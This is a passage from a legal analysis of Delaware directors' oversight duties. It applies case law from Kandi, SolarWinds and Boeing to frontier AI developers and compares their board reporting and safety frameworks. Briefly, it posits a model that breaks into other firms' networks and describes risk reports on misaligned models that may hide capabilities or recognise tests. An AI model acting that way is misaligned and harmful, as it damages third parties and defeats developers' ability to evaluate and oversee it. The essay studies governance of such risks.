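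These cases rest on a narrow set of facts. All three companies operated in China and reached American investors through a reverse merger, in which a private business takes over an existing American corporation, and each showed signs of possible fraud. Shannon and Kelly (2014), two Delaware lawyers, count three rulings of this kind in 2013 alone in *Delaware Chancery Court Clarifies Delaware Boards' Fiduciary Oversight Duties*. Operating in China was not enough by itself. In August 2013, the court dismissed claims against the board of China Automotive Systems, whose audit committee had allegedly hired an unlicensed auditor (Potter Anderson, *In re China Auto. Sys. Inc. Deriv. Litig*). *Three Is Not A Trend*, a lawyers' note on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020), argues that the Kandi ruling did not change the law. That seems right, because Laster applied a standard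 from 2003. Directors of an established AI company could fairly say that their situation is different, but the reasoning about short meetings and missing papers does not depend on where a company operates.

### SolarWinds and the committee that never reported

SolarWinds sold network management software to large companies and American government agencies. In December 2020 it learned that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, exposing up to 18,000 customers. Its stock fell almost 40 per cent. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery, who had also decided the Fuqi case, dismissed the suit in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022).

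SolarWinds' audit committee and its nominating and governance committee were both responsible for cybersecurity. In February 2019, four months after the company went public, managers briefed the governance committee. They stressed how serious the risk was for a company with access to its customers' systems, and reported that they had used their incident response process 94 times in 2018. Two months later the committee amended its charter to name cybersecurity as a major risk. The slides from the briefing listed a possible follow-up discussion for the next January, but nobody scheduled it.

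Neither committee reported to the full board on cybersecurity in the 26 months between the stock market listing and the discovery of the attack, and the full board never discussed the subject in that time. In November 2019 an outsider told the technology staff that someone at the company had been using the password "solarwinds123", but stockholders did not allege that any director heard about it.

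Glasscock thought the committees' conduct "far from ideal" but refused to infer bad faith. He accepted that "nominal acts of delegation" do not protect directors, for example when a committee fails to meet or ignores serious misconduct after learning of it. But the governance committee had met, heard a briefing and discussed it. The stockholders alleged only that the audit committee had not discussed cybersecurity, not that it had failed to meet. He distinguished a "subpar" line of reporting from committee to board from an utter failure to attempt one. He also treated a committee's agenda, and its decisions about what to report to the board, as matters of business judgment.

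He also examined the directors who did not sit on either committee. He wrote that a careful director would have worried about hearing nothing for 26 months, but that failing to ask for a report was carelessness unless the director knew the committee was not doing its work. Even bad faith inside a committee would not necessarily implicate the rest of the board. This matters for demand futility because stockholders have to disqualify at least half the board. At Kandi, the three audit committee members and the chief executive were four of the six directors. If a three-member safety committee on a twelve-member board did nothing for years, stockholders would still have to disqualify three more directors.

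In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), three justices of the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in a one-paragraph order that adopted only Glasscock's reasons.

### Why the cases came out differently

Time spent on the risk does not explain the results. Kandi's committee held five meetings in just under 27 months, totalling three and three-quarter hours, and discussed related-party deals at most of them. The SolarWinds complaint described one cybersecurity briefing over a similar period. If judges measured attention to the risk, the claim against SolarWinds' directors would have been stronger than the one against Kandi's.

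The biggest difference between Kandi and SolarWinds is what the directors already knew. Kandi had publicly admitted that its controls were failing and that its audit committee was part of the problem. When that committee went almost a year without meeting, its members could hardly have believed the existing arrangements were adequate. The briefing at SolarWinds described a serious threat that the company was handling. Glasscock found nothing in the briefing that required the board to act, and called it an instance of oversight.

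Kandi's directors also had reason to distrust the managers who gave them information, because those managers had for years left a customer owned by the chief executive's son out of the company's disclosures. The SolarWinds complaint contained nothing comparable.

Kandi's directors were also neglecting duties written into securities law, which requires listed companies to keep accurate accounts and disclose related-party deals. Glasscock found no binding rule on how SolarWinds had to protect its systems. The stockholders had relied on a New York Stock Exchange guide and on disclosure guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. He did not regard either as positive law on cybersecurity procedures. He assumed, without deciding, that the directors had a known duty to act on cybersecurity. His ruling therefore gives less protection to a board that neglects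 a risk regulated by statute.

Glasscock acknowledged some tension with the Kandi ruling, *Hughes v. Hu*. After concluding that the committees' silence did not show intentional neglect by the board, he cited that case in a footnote with "But see", a signal lawyers use for contrary authority. He did not explain how to reconcile the two rulings.

The distinction between nominal and weak systems is useful for asking what directors knew. Members who know their committee is not doing its job differ from members who wrongly think it is doing enough, even if both committees meet equally rarely. The distinction is much less useful for judging committees from the outside. A judge who starts with how the committee functions in general, as Glasscock did, will find a real system more often than one who asks what the committee learned about the particular danger, as Zurn did with Boeing's audit committee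 in 2021.

### How stockholders prove that a committee did nothing

The books-and-records demand is stockholders' main tool for showing what happened inside a boardroom. A stockholder asks the company in writing to inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement, and can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection if the company refuses. The Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Court Refuses to Dismiss Caremark Claims* (2013) recommends the China Agritech opinion as a guide to using this procedure before an oversight suit.

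The process can be slow. Kandi's stockholder demanded company records in May 2017. The board did not respond, so he went to court, and the company produced documents after nearly a year of negotiation. He filed his 116-page oversight complaint in February 2019. China Agritech's stockholder received 227 pages, about half of them in Chinese, and the missing documents proved as useful as those produced.

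A court can treat a missing document as evidence that something did not happen, as Zurn did in Boeing (2021). In the Kandi case, the company had agreed in writing that any requested documents it had not produced either did not exist or were protected by legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. Laster held that if the company would be expected to have a document of an event and produced none, he could infer that the event did not happen. The first minutes the company produced on the relevant topics dated from May 2014, so he inferred that there had been no earlier meeting about them. He also inferred that the policies the committee had supposedly approved either did not exist or placed no real limits on insiders. He justified these inferences by noting that a company has every reason to hand over documents that help its directors.

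Legal privilege makes this inference riskier for AI developers. A developer may investigate a dangerous model through its lawyers so that outsiders can't obtain the findings. The Kandi agreement allowed for privileged papers, and Laster still drew his inferences. On that reasoning, if a safety committee's only serious discussions appear in privileged memos, a court could infer that they never happened.

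Missing minutes can also wrongly suggest that a committee never discussed a risk. The SolarWinds complaint alleged that the audit committee had never discussed cybersecurity. After the stockholders sued, the defendants found minutes of an April 2020 discussion, which the company should have handed over earlier. Glasscock didn't decide whether he could consider the minutes, because the directors won without them. In a closer case, an error like that might keep the suit from being dismissed.

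### What the 2025 amendment changed

Before 2025, section 220 did not define "books and records", and judges decided how far an inspection went. They looked first to formal board papers, but the Delaware Supreme Court decided in *KT4 Partners v. Palantir Technologies* (2019) that a court could order a company to produce emails if it did its business informally.

Delaware's legislature narrowed stockholders' inspection rights in March 2025, and Section 220 now lists the records they can inspect. For an oversight claim, the main items are minutes of board and committee meetings, records of any action the board or a committee took, and materials given to directors in connection with those actions. The list also includes director and officer independence questionnaires. It does not include emails between managers, engineers' test results or internal messages. The stockholder must describe the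 purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The company may also require any later complaint to incorporate everything it produced, so that a judge can read quotations in context.

A stockholder can obtain records beyond the list in two situations. If a company has no minutes of its board or committee meetings, the court may order it to produce their functional equivalent, which could include emails. If minutes exist but leave important questions open, the stockholder must show a compelling need for other specific records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential, which is a high standard for someone who has not yet seen them.

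As a result, a company with thin minutes may be better protected than a company with none. Where no minutes exist, the stockholder can ask for other records instead and invite the court to infer that the committee never met. Thin minutes probably block that request and weaken the inference. The minutes of the SolarWinds briefing recorded little more than the topic and that a "discussion ensued", and Glasscock counted the discussion in the directors' favour. Brief minutes are still risky for directors. If the committee spent two hours questioning the head of safety testing, minutes that name only the topic will not show it, and Kandi's directors lost partly because their papers showed so little work.

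The wording about materials connected with "actions taken" is also unclear when a safety committee receives a briefing but does not vote, as often happens. A company could argue that the slides from such a meeting fall outside the list because the committee took no action. Stockholders would reply that deciding not to act is itself a decision, especially when the briefing concerns whether to release a model. A developer that won this argument would keep the slides from its stockholders, but might also lose its best evidence that the committee was informed.

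The amendment probably changes little in cases like China Agritech, because the statute still covers audit committee minutes. It makes cases about filtered information harder, because if managers soften a test result before it reaches the directors, the stockholder will normally see only the softened version. Outside sources are more useful in those cases. China Agritech's stockholder framed his demand around an investigator's public report calling the company a scam, and Kandi's drew on a regulator's disciplinary order against the company's former auditor. In a suit against an AI developer, findings from a government inquiry or statements by former employees could serve the same purpose.

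### One safety committee in five versions

This example returns to the imagined AI developer whose model broke into other firms' computer systems. The developer is a Delaware corporation with an exculpation clause and eight directors. Two years before the accident, four of them formed a safety committee with a charter that covers catastrophic misuse of the company's models. The example also assumes that the developer broke a binding law in the course of the accident, because every version would be harder for stockholders without that. The table gives estimates, based on rulings about other industries, of how strong a case stockholders would have at the motion to dismiss.

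| What the committee did | Claim that there was no reporting system | Claim that directors ignored red flags |
|---|---|---|
| Never met | Strong | Weak, unless warnings reached directors some other way |
| Met, but saw no data on model risk | Arguable | Weak, for the same reason |
| Saw only summaries filtered by managers | Weak, unless directors had reason to distrust them | Weak, with the same exception |
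| Saw full data but could not stop a release | Very weak | Arguable to strong, if the data contained a clear warning |
| Saw full data and used its power | Very weak | Weak |

China Agritech is the closest precedent for a committee that never met. Written consents would not help the directors much, since China Agritech's committee signed three and the claim still went ahead. Their best answer would be that the full board handled catastrophic misuse itself, as the law permits. Otherwise they would have to explain why they created a committee for a danger they recognised and then never used it. The cases do not settle how long a committee can go without meeting before a court infers bad faith. Two years seems long when the company is releasing models throughout, but Glasscock excused a committee's failure to report to the board for 26 months, partly because SolarWinds was new to public markets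 and dealing with the pandemic.

**A committee that met without data on model risk.** In this hypothetical, a committee holds eight quarterly meetings about public relations, pending legislation and the wording of the published safety framework, but the directors never see the results of a test for dangerous capabilities. Stockholders would cite Boeing (2021) to argue that meetings about other subjects do not amount to oversight of model risk, and Kandi to highlight the gap between the charter and the committee's work. The directors would cite SolarWinds, where a single briefing was enough for the judge to find that the committee was functioning. The outcome is less predictable here than in the other versions. Stockholders would do better if the charter required the committee to review test results and its members knew that the tests existed, since directors who never ask for a report they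 know about will have difficulty claiming ignorance.

Suppose the head of research sends the committee a two-page summary each quarter and leaves out the worst results. Directors may rely on officers in good faith, and these summaries arrive on a schedule, unlike the occasional reports that Boeing's chief executive chose to send. If the committee had no reason to suspect the omissions, a court would probably find that the directors could not have ignored results they never knew about, as Glasscock did with the password. If the directors learned that an earlier summary hid a failed test and still accepted summaries from the same person, the case would resemble Kandi, where the committee kept deferring to managers who had already reported inaccurately. Courts have not said how much a board must do to check managers' reports on a mission-critical risk when nothing looks wrong. After the 2025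 amendment, stockholders may also struggle to discover that anyone filtered the reports.

A safety committee may see every test result but have no power to stop a release. None of these cases requires a committee to have a veto, so a claim that the company had no oversight system would almost certainly fail. But the committee members would have read the results. If the tests showed that the model could break into networks unaided, and the chief executive released it anyway, stockholders would ask what the members did next. They could have taken the matter to the full board, which can legally overrule the chief executive whatever the committee's charter says. Members who did so would have a good defence, and stockholders would then ask what the rest of the board did. Members who kept quiet could not easily rely on their lack of a veto. Resigning instead may give only limited protection, since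 the two directors who resigned in protest in Fuqi were still defendants. Courts have not settled whether a committee with information but no authority counts as a reasonable system, because they have mostly considered boards that lacked the information.

A committee might see everything and use its power, delaying one release for further testing, sending another model back for stronger safeguards, and approving a third, which later causes the accident. Its record would look much like Boeing's in 2026, when Zurn wrote that Delaware law does not make directors liable "merely because a general risk materialized". Stockholders could criticise the decision to approve the third model, but the exculpation clause protects directors who made a careless decision in good faith. Stockholders would need more specific evidence, such as a test result that predicted this particular attack and an explanation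 from the committee that no honest director could have believed. They could also try to show that the directors knew the release was illegal when they approved it, and good oversight by the committee would be no defence to that claim.

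## What frontier AI developers have put in place

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. A first-prong claim would depend largely on how safety findings reach the directors, which only OpenAI and Anthropic have explained in any detail. In the ice-cream and Boeing cases, judges asked what the board itself had arranged to hear, and how often. For an AI developer, who sets the danger thresholds, who can hold back a release, and who outside the company checks the work are also relevant.

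In their documents, the companies promise to follow certain procedures. The documents can show that a reporting system exists on paper, but board minutes and papers are needed to show that anyone used it.

### OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board's legal power to dismiss him was never in doubt, yet the dismissal did not last, which is a reason to treat formal powers over releases with some caution.

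OpenAI's new board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee, and Altman left. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. OpenAI announced that managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

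OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two levels of danger, High and Critical. An internal group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes recommendations to the chief executive or someone he designates, who decides. The board's safety committee can review those decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them.

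In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions. Four of the conditions bear on board oversight:

- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.
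- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the safety information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board.

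A first-prong claim against OpenAI's directors looks weak, because the safety committee has its own chair, receives regular briefings and can stop releases. Stockholders' best argument is that the committee belongs to the nonprofit parent, while a derivative suit would concern the company's own directors. The conditions guarantee that information goes from the company's board to the committee chair, but they do not clearly require the committee to report back. SolarWinds' directors defeated an oversight claim despite a similar lack of reporting from committee to board. OpenAI's position is probably stronger, because nearly all the nonprofit's directors also joined the company's board at the restructuring. D'Angelo, for example, is a director of the company as well as a committee member, so the company's board includes someone who knows what the committee learns. No Delaware court appears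 to have decided whether a parent organisation's committee counts as a subsidiary board's own effort.

The schedule is also open to challenge because OpenAI tied the briefings to major releases rather than to fixed dates. A company that releases models often will brief its committee often, but those briefings may not cover models that only employees use, which can also cause accidents.

### Anthropic's reports to its board

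Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, so anyone can now buy the stock needed to bring a derivative suit over its directors' later conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered its shares for sale, describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation whose purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic has also warned that its technology could kill up to eight billion people. These statements make one part of such a suit easy, because the directors could hardly claim not to know that catastrophic risk was central to the business.

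The thresholds are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the version that took effect on 8 July 2026 describes four kinds of dangerous capability:

- giving significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the scarce experts without whom a well-funded team could not develop novel weapons of this kind;
- carrying out sabotage, in the case of AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive assets;
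- automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams in fields such as AI itself.

Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to apply whatever its competitors do, and separately lists stricter safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how an earlier version of the policy instead tied required safeguards to capability levels and included a commitment to pause.

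Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its released models and on some it uses only internally. Staff experts draft it, and colleagues and usually trusted outsiders criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism of it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. Seeing the criticism helps directors tell whether managers have played down a finding.

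The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives an idea of what directors receive. It assesses the danger of a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, through a series of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists reasons the claims could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Boeing's directors received nothing comparable on aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes.

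Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose to send the report to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Managers must update the board each quarter on these reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and promptly notify it of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. The board must also approve changes to the policy.

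Anthropic's policy provides the kind of board reporting system that the Supreme Court found missing at Blue Bell. The board hears about the risk on a schedule, and managers do not choose whether to report. If Anthropic followed the policy, a first-prong claim would be weak. Stockholders would have to show that the company did not follow it, for example that Risk Reports reached the directors months late or that nobody sent the quarterly updates.

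The policy has weaknesses that would matter more to a red-flag claim or to the company's actual safety. Directors normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. The policy does not specify who judges whether that argument is a major part of the case, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy. The officer who needs the directors' approval may therefore also decide whether it is required.

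Risk Reports are also not timed to model releases. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not expressly require anyone to send the analysis to the board. The policy also sets no deadline for telling directors about an accident, whereas Boeing had a 24-hour target. Under the General Motors ruling, both points would only be arguments for a better system.

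Outside review is partly voluntary. Anthropic must commission a full external review of a Risk Report if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted copy within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

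Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. It will publish its own risk assessments, which could become an important source of bad news that does not pass through the executives, provided that directors read them.

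### Anthropic's Trust and its new board committee

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct counterpart at the other companies. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic as outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics that gains power over time to elect most of the board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it has five members, none of whom has a financial interest in the company. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that they include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

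The trustees hold a special class of share that lets them elect and remove the directors the prospectus calls Class T, who make up a majority of the board. This does not let the Trust dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so it would have to act through directors.

The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board is less firm than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three of the seven directors and other stockholders elect three more. The seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes in those other elections. The Trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders are likely to control the committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, the company's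 president and a co-founder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The Trust is of limited value in defending a first-prong claim, regardless of who is right about its power. Trustees are not directors, so briefing the Trust does not inform the board. A warning that reached the Trust but not the board could even hurt the directors, because stockholders could show that the company was able to report danger upwards but left out its own board. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem for Risk Reports, which go to both the Trust and the board.

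The prospectus also disclosed a safety and risk committee of the board. Reuters names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, neither of whom belongs to Anthropic's management. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* directs its reports to the full board and gives the committee no role. The committee's value as evidence will depend on whether it examines test results or mainly discusses risk in general.

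Stockholders alleging that the two-member committee neglected its work would also need to implicate at least two other directors, because at least half of a seven-member board means four. They might find those directors among the ones who received the same Risk Reports.

Books-and-records demands and derivative suits matter more at Anthropic than at an ordinary listed company because public stockholders have few other ways to influence the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that the founders' votes leave public stockholders with only 49.9 per cent of the voting power on general matters, even if they act together. They also cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. Sharma's (2026) *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, though no document can establish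 this in advance.

### Alphabet

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a Delaware corporation. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the February 2025 version, when a model approaches one of these levels, councils of Google and Google DeepMind managers review and approve a response plan. Google names several such councils in the framework but no committee of Alphabet's board, and sets no schedule for reporting to directors.

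Google's framework shows most clearly why a published framework is not a board reporting system. Google's staff could test a model, find that it has nearly reached a threshold for cyberattacks, write a response plan and get a council's approval, exactly as the framework requires. The company would then have kept its public promise without any director having to be told. Boeing's Safety Review Board also dealt with safety below the level of the directors, and Zurn did not count it as board oversight.

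Alphabet's directors may well hear about these tests. If they do, it must be through an arrangement outside the framework, which they would need to prove from their own documents.

Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance in a 2025 settlement of a stockholder suit. Two Michigan pension funds had led the derivative suit in federal court in California, alleging that Alphabet's directors and executives had exposed the company to liability for antitrust violations. Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance. The new committee would take over work previously done by the audit committee. Below the board, a committee of senior vice presidents would report to the chief executive, and another committee would include product managers and compliance staff. The reforms must remain in place for at least four years.

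Like the committee that Boeing's board created for aircraft safety, the new committee gives directors a dedicated forum and a set of reports. But the settlement dealt with antitrust and regulatory compliance, and "compliance" does not obviously include a model's ability to break into a power grid. As with Boeing's audit committee, a court could ask whether the new committee had taken on that danger. The directors would have a better answer if the committee's charter or agendas mentioned frontier models, or if a law made the framework binding and so brought it within regulatory compliance.

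Alphabet's directors have another defence that Anthropic's would lack. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so stockholders would have to argue that catastrophic AI risk is mission-critical for a company with several large businesses. They could reply that most of those businesses now use AI, and could cite Boeing, which made military and space products as well as airliners. Even so, the argument is harder than at a company that sells little besides AI models. A first-prong claim against Alphabet's directors is therefore arguable, and much would depend on documents that stockholders have not seen.

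### Meta

Meta, also incorporated in Delaware, published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Under the framework, Meta classed a model as high or critical risk according to how much it would help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. Meta said it would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the danger, and would stop developing a critical-risk one. Senior managers would review the assessments, but Meta gave no board committee a role in that process.

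Meta's board has a privacy committee, which the company's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required. Stockholders later sued Meta's directors and officers in Delaware over earlier privacy failures, in a case that included an oversight claim, and the defendants settled in July 2025 on the second day of trial. The privacy committee would do little to help directors accused of ignoring catastrophic AI risk. Stockholders could even use it against them, with an argument like the one drawn from Medtronic in the Boeing case, that Meta's directors know what dedicated oversight of a serious danger looks like because they already have it for privacy.

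Meta's audit and risk committee oversees major risks in general, and directors would probably rely on it. As at Alphabet, whether that is enough depends on how narrowly a court defines the risk. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising, so its directors could likewise dispute that catastrophic AI risk is mission-critical.

### xAI and SpaceX

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published the most numerical of the five frameworks. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set limits such as answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about subjects like biological weapons. It assigned particular risks to members of staff and let employees raise concerns anonymously, but it described no reporting to directors. A precise threshold is useful to engineers. It does nothing for a first-prong defence unless someone tells the board when a model exceeds it.

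Delaware law would probably not govern a suit against directors over an accident involving xAI's model, Grok. xAI originally incorporated in Nevada. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, two years after moving its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. A SpaceX stockholder would therefore sue SpaceX's directors, mainly under Texas law.

Texas courts may look to Delaware rulings but do not have to follow them. In 2025 Texas enacted a statutory presumption that directors of listed companies, and of other companies that opt in, act in good faith. A stockholder must rebut the presumption and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. The same law lets some companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3 per cent for bringing a derivative suit. At a company of SpaceX's size, a 3 per cent stake would be worth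 billions of dollars. Nevada's statute similarly limits directors' liability to fraud, intentional misconduct and knowing violations of law.

A board that made no effort to stay informed about a known danger might still fall within "intentional misconduct", since Delaware's test also depends on what directors knew. But a stockholder could not assume that a Texas judge would apply the Blue Bell ruling.

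### The five companies compared

The table gives each company's position based on its published framework and, for OpenAI and Anthropic, governance commitments. The last row gives an estimate of how strong a first-prong claim would be at the motion to dismiss, assuming the company followed its own documents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet (Google) | Meta | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
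| Document with the thresholds | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Safety Framework | Frontier AI Framework | Risk Management Framework |
| Board body that receives results | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit parent | Full board | None named | None named | None named |
| Schedule | Briefings on major releases | Risk Report every three to six months, breach reports every quarter | None stated for directors | None stated for directors | None stated for directors |
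| Who can delay or stop a release | Chief executive, with the committee and board able to overrule him | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval needed in some cases | Management councils | Senior managers | Managers |
| Who checks from outside | Two attorneys general, on the 2025 conditions | METR and other evaluators, and a yearly reviewer of procedure | No one with a stated line to the board | No one with a stated line to the board | No one with a stated line to the board |
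| State of incorporation | Delaware | Delaware | Delaware | Delaware | Texas (xAI began in Nevada) |
| First-prong claim | Weak | Weak | Arguable | Arguable | Depends on Texas law |

Every board in the table can still overrule its chief executive. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the documents also give the directors reason to know that there is a decision to overrule.

### How independent reviewers score the frameworks

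*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed independent scoring of these frameworks. The researchers worked at or with SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They compared twelve companies' frameworks with 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

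Governance had the widest gap between typical and best practice among the companies. A company that adopted the strongest governance practices found among the twelve would score 75 per cent, but the median was 20 per cent. Most of the frameworks did not provide for a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion, three others scored 25 per cent for mentioning something similar, and the rest scored nothing. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, the staff who check a company's own procedures. Many frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

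These scores are a poor guide to the outcome of an oversight claim. The four headings appear to be weighted equally, since their best possible scores average 54 per cent, the overall figure. Board oversight is only one of six topics under governance, so a company could rise or fall a long way in the ranking without changing anything about its board. The reviewers also scored companies' written commitments, not their conduct. If a developer's committee met monthly but its framework did not mention the meetings, the developer would get no credit for them, though its directors could use the minutes in court.

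A low score would not establish bad faith, but it could help stockholders because committee members who received the assessment would have notice of particular gaps. The benchmark also weakens the defence that nobody knew how to oversee this technology, because several of the best practices came from the company's competitors.

The scores, which Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025, also predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and the disclosure of its new board committee. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, issued its *AI Safety Index*, which grades company conduct more broadly. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are more recent and examine the company's reasoning about its own models. They could show a court whether the information was sound,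 but not whether the directors received it or what they did with it.

### What outsiders cannot see

Stockholders preparing a first-prong claim would need facts that the five companies' frameworks do not contain, such as how often directors discussed dangerous capabilities, what papers they received, and whether those papers contained test results or only a manager's conclusions. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether OpenAI's committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

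Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since a detailed account of how a model helps to make a weapon would be dangerous. But it also makes the table's estimates least reliable for the companies that have published least. Alphabet's and Meta's directors may receive excellent reports under unpublished internal rules, in which case a first-prong claim against them would fail as quickly as one against Anthropic's directors.

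Anthropic's documents could also be used against its directors. Because the company has published exactly what its directors should receive and when, a stockholder can draft a precise request under section 220 for each Risk Report sent to the board, each quarterly update and the minutes of the meetings that considered them. If the company produced nothing for one of those quarters, a judge could infer that the documents did not exist, as Laster did about Kandi's missing policies. Stockholders of a developer that had made no such commitments would have no list to check against, but its directors would have to prove their efforts some other way.

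## When a published safety framework becomes a legal duty

An AI developer that releases a model without running the tests its safety framework promises has not necessarily broken the law. Whether the release was illegal often decides an oversight suit, because Delaware courts let directors judge which lawful risks to take but do not let them have the company break the law. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow their published frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027 and 2028.

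### Business risk and positive law

Business risk is the chance that a lawful decision turns out badly. Positive law means binding statutes and regulations, not voluntary commitments or company policies. The Court of Chancery separated the two in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009), after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. Stockholders alleged that the directors had ignored plain signs that the housing market was failing, but the court dismissed the oversight claims. In passages that Zurn quotes in Boeing (2026), the court called a duty to monitor business risk "fundamentally different" from the duty recognised in the Caremark case. It thought a judge looking back could almost never tell whether directors had weighed a risk properly.

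The court let the stockholders' oversight claim proceed in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019). Clovis was a small drug company whose prospects depended on a lung cancer treatment. According to the complaint, managers counted unconfirmed patient responses as successes, which made the drug look more effective than it was, and the directors saw signs of this and did nothing. The court distinguished oversight of business risk from oversight of compliance with positive law, including "regulatory mandates", and federal rules closely governed drug trials. *Clovis* may be the most useful of these precedents for AI companies because the managers allegedly departed from a testing protocol that the company itself had adopted.

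In Boeing (2026), Zurn quoted an earlier ruling on the distinction: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Boeing's directors knew that the workforce was inexperienced and that defective parts needed repair. The stockholders cited these problems as warnings, but Zurn classed them as business risk. The stockholders also said that the board had approved production targets the factories could not meet safely or legally. Since they did not claim that the targets themselves broke any law, Zurn treated the targets as a business decision. She contrasted this with the Massey case, in which the lawbreaking was allegedly deliberate.

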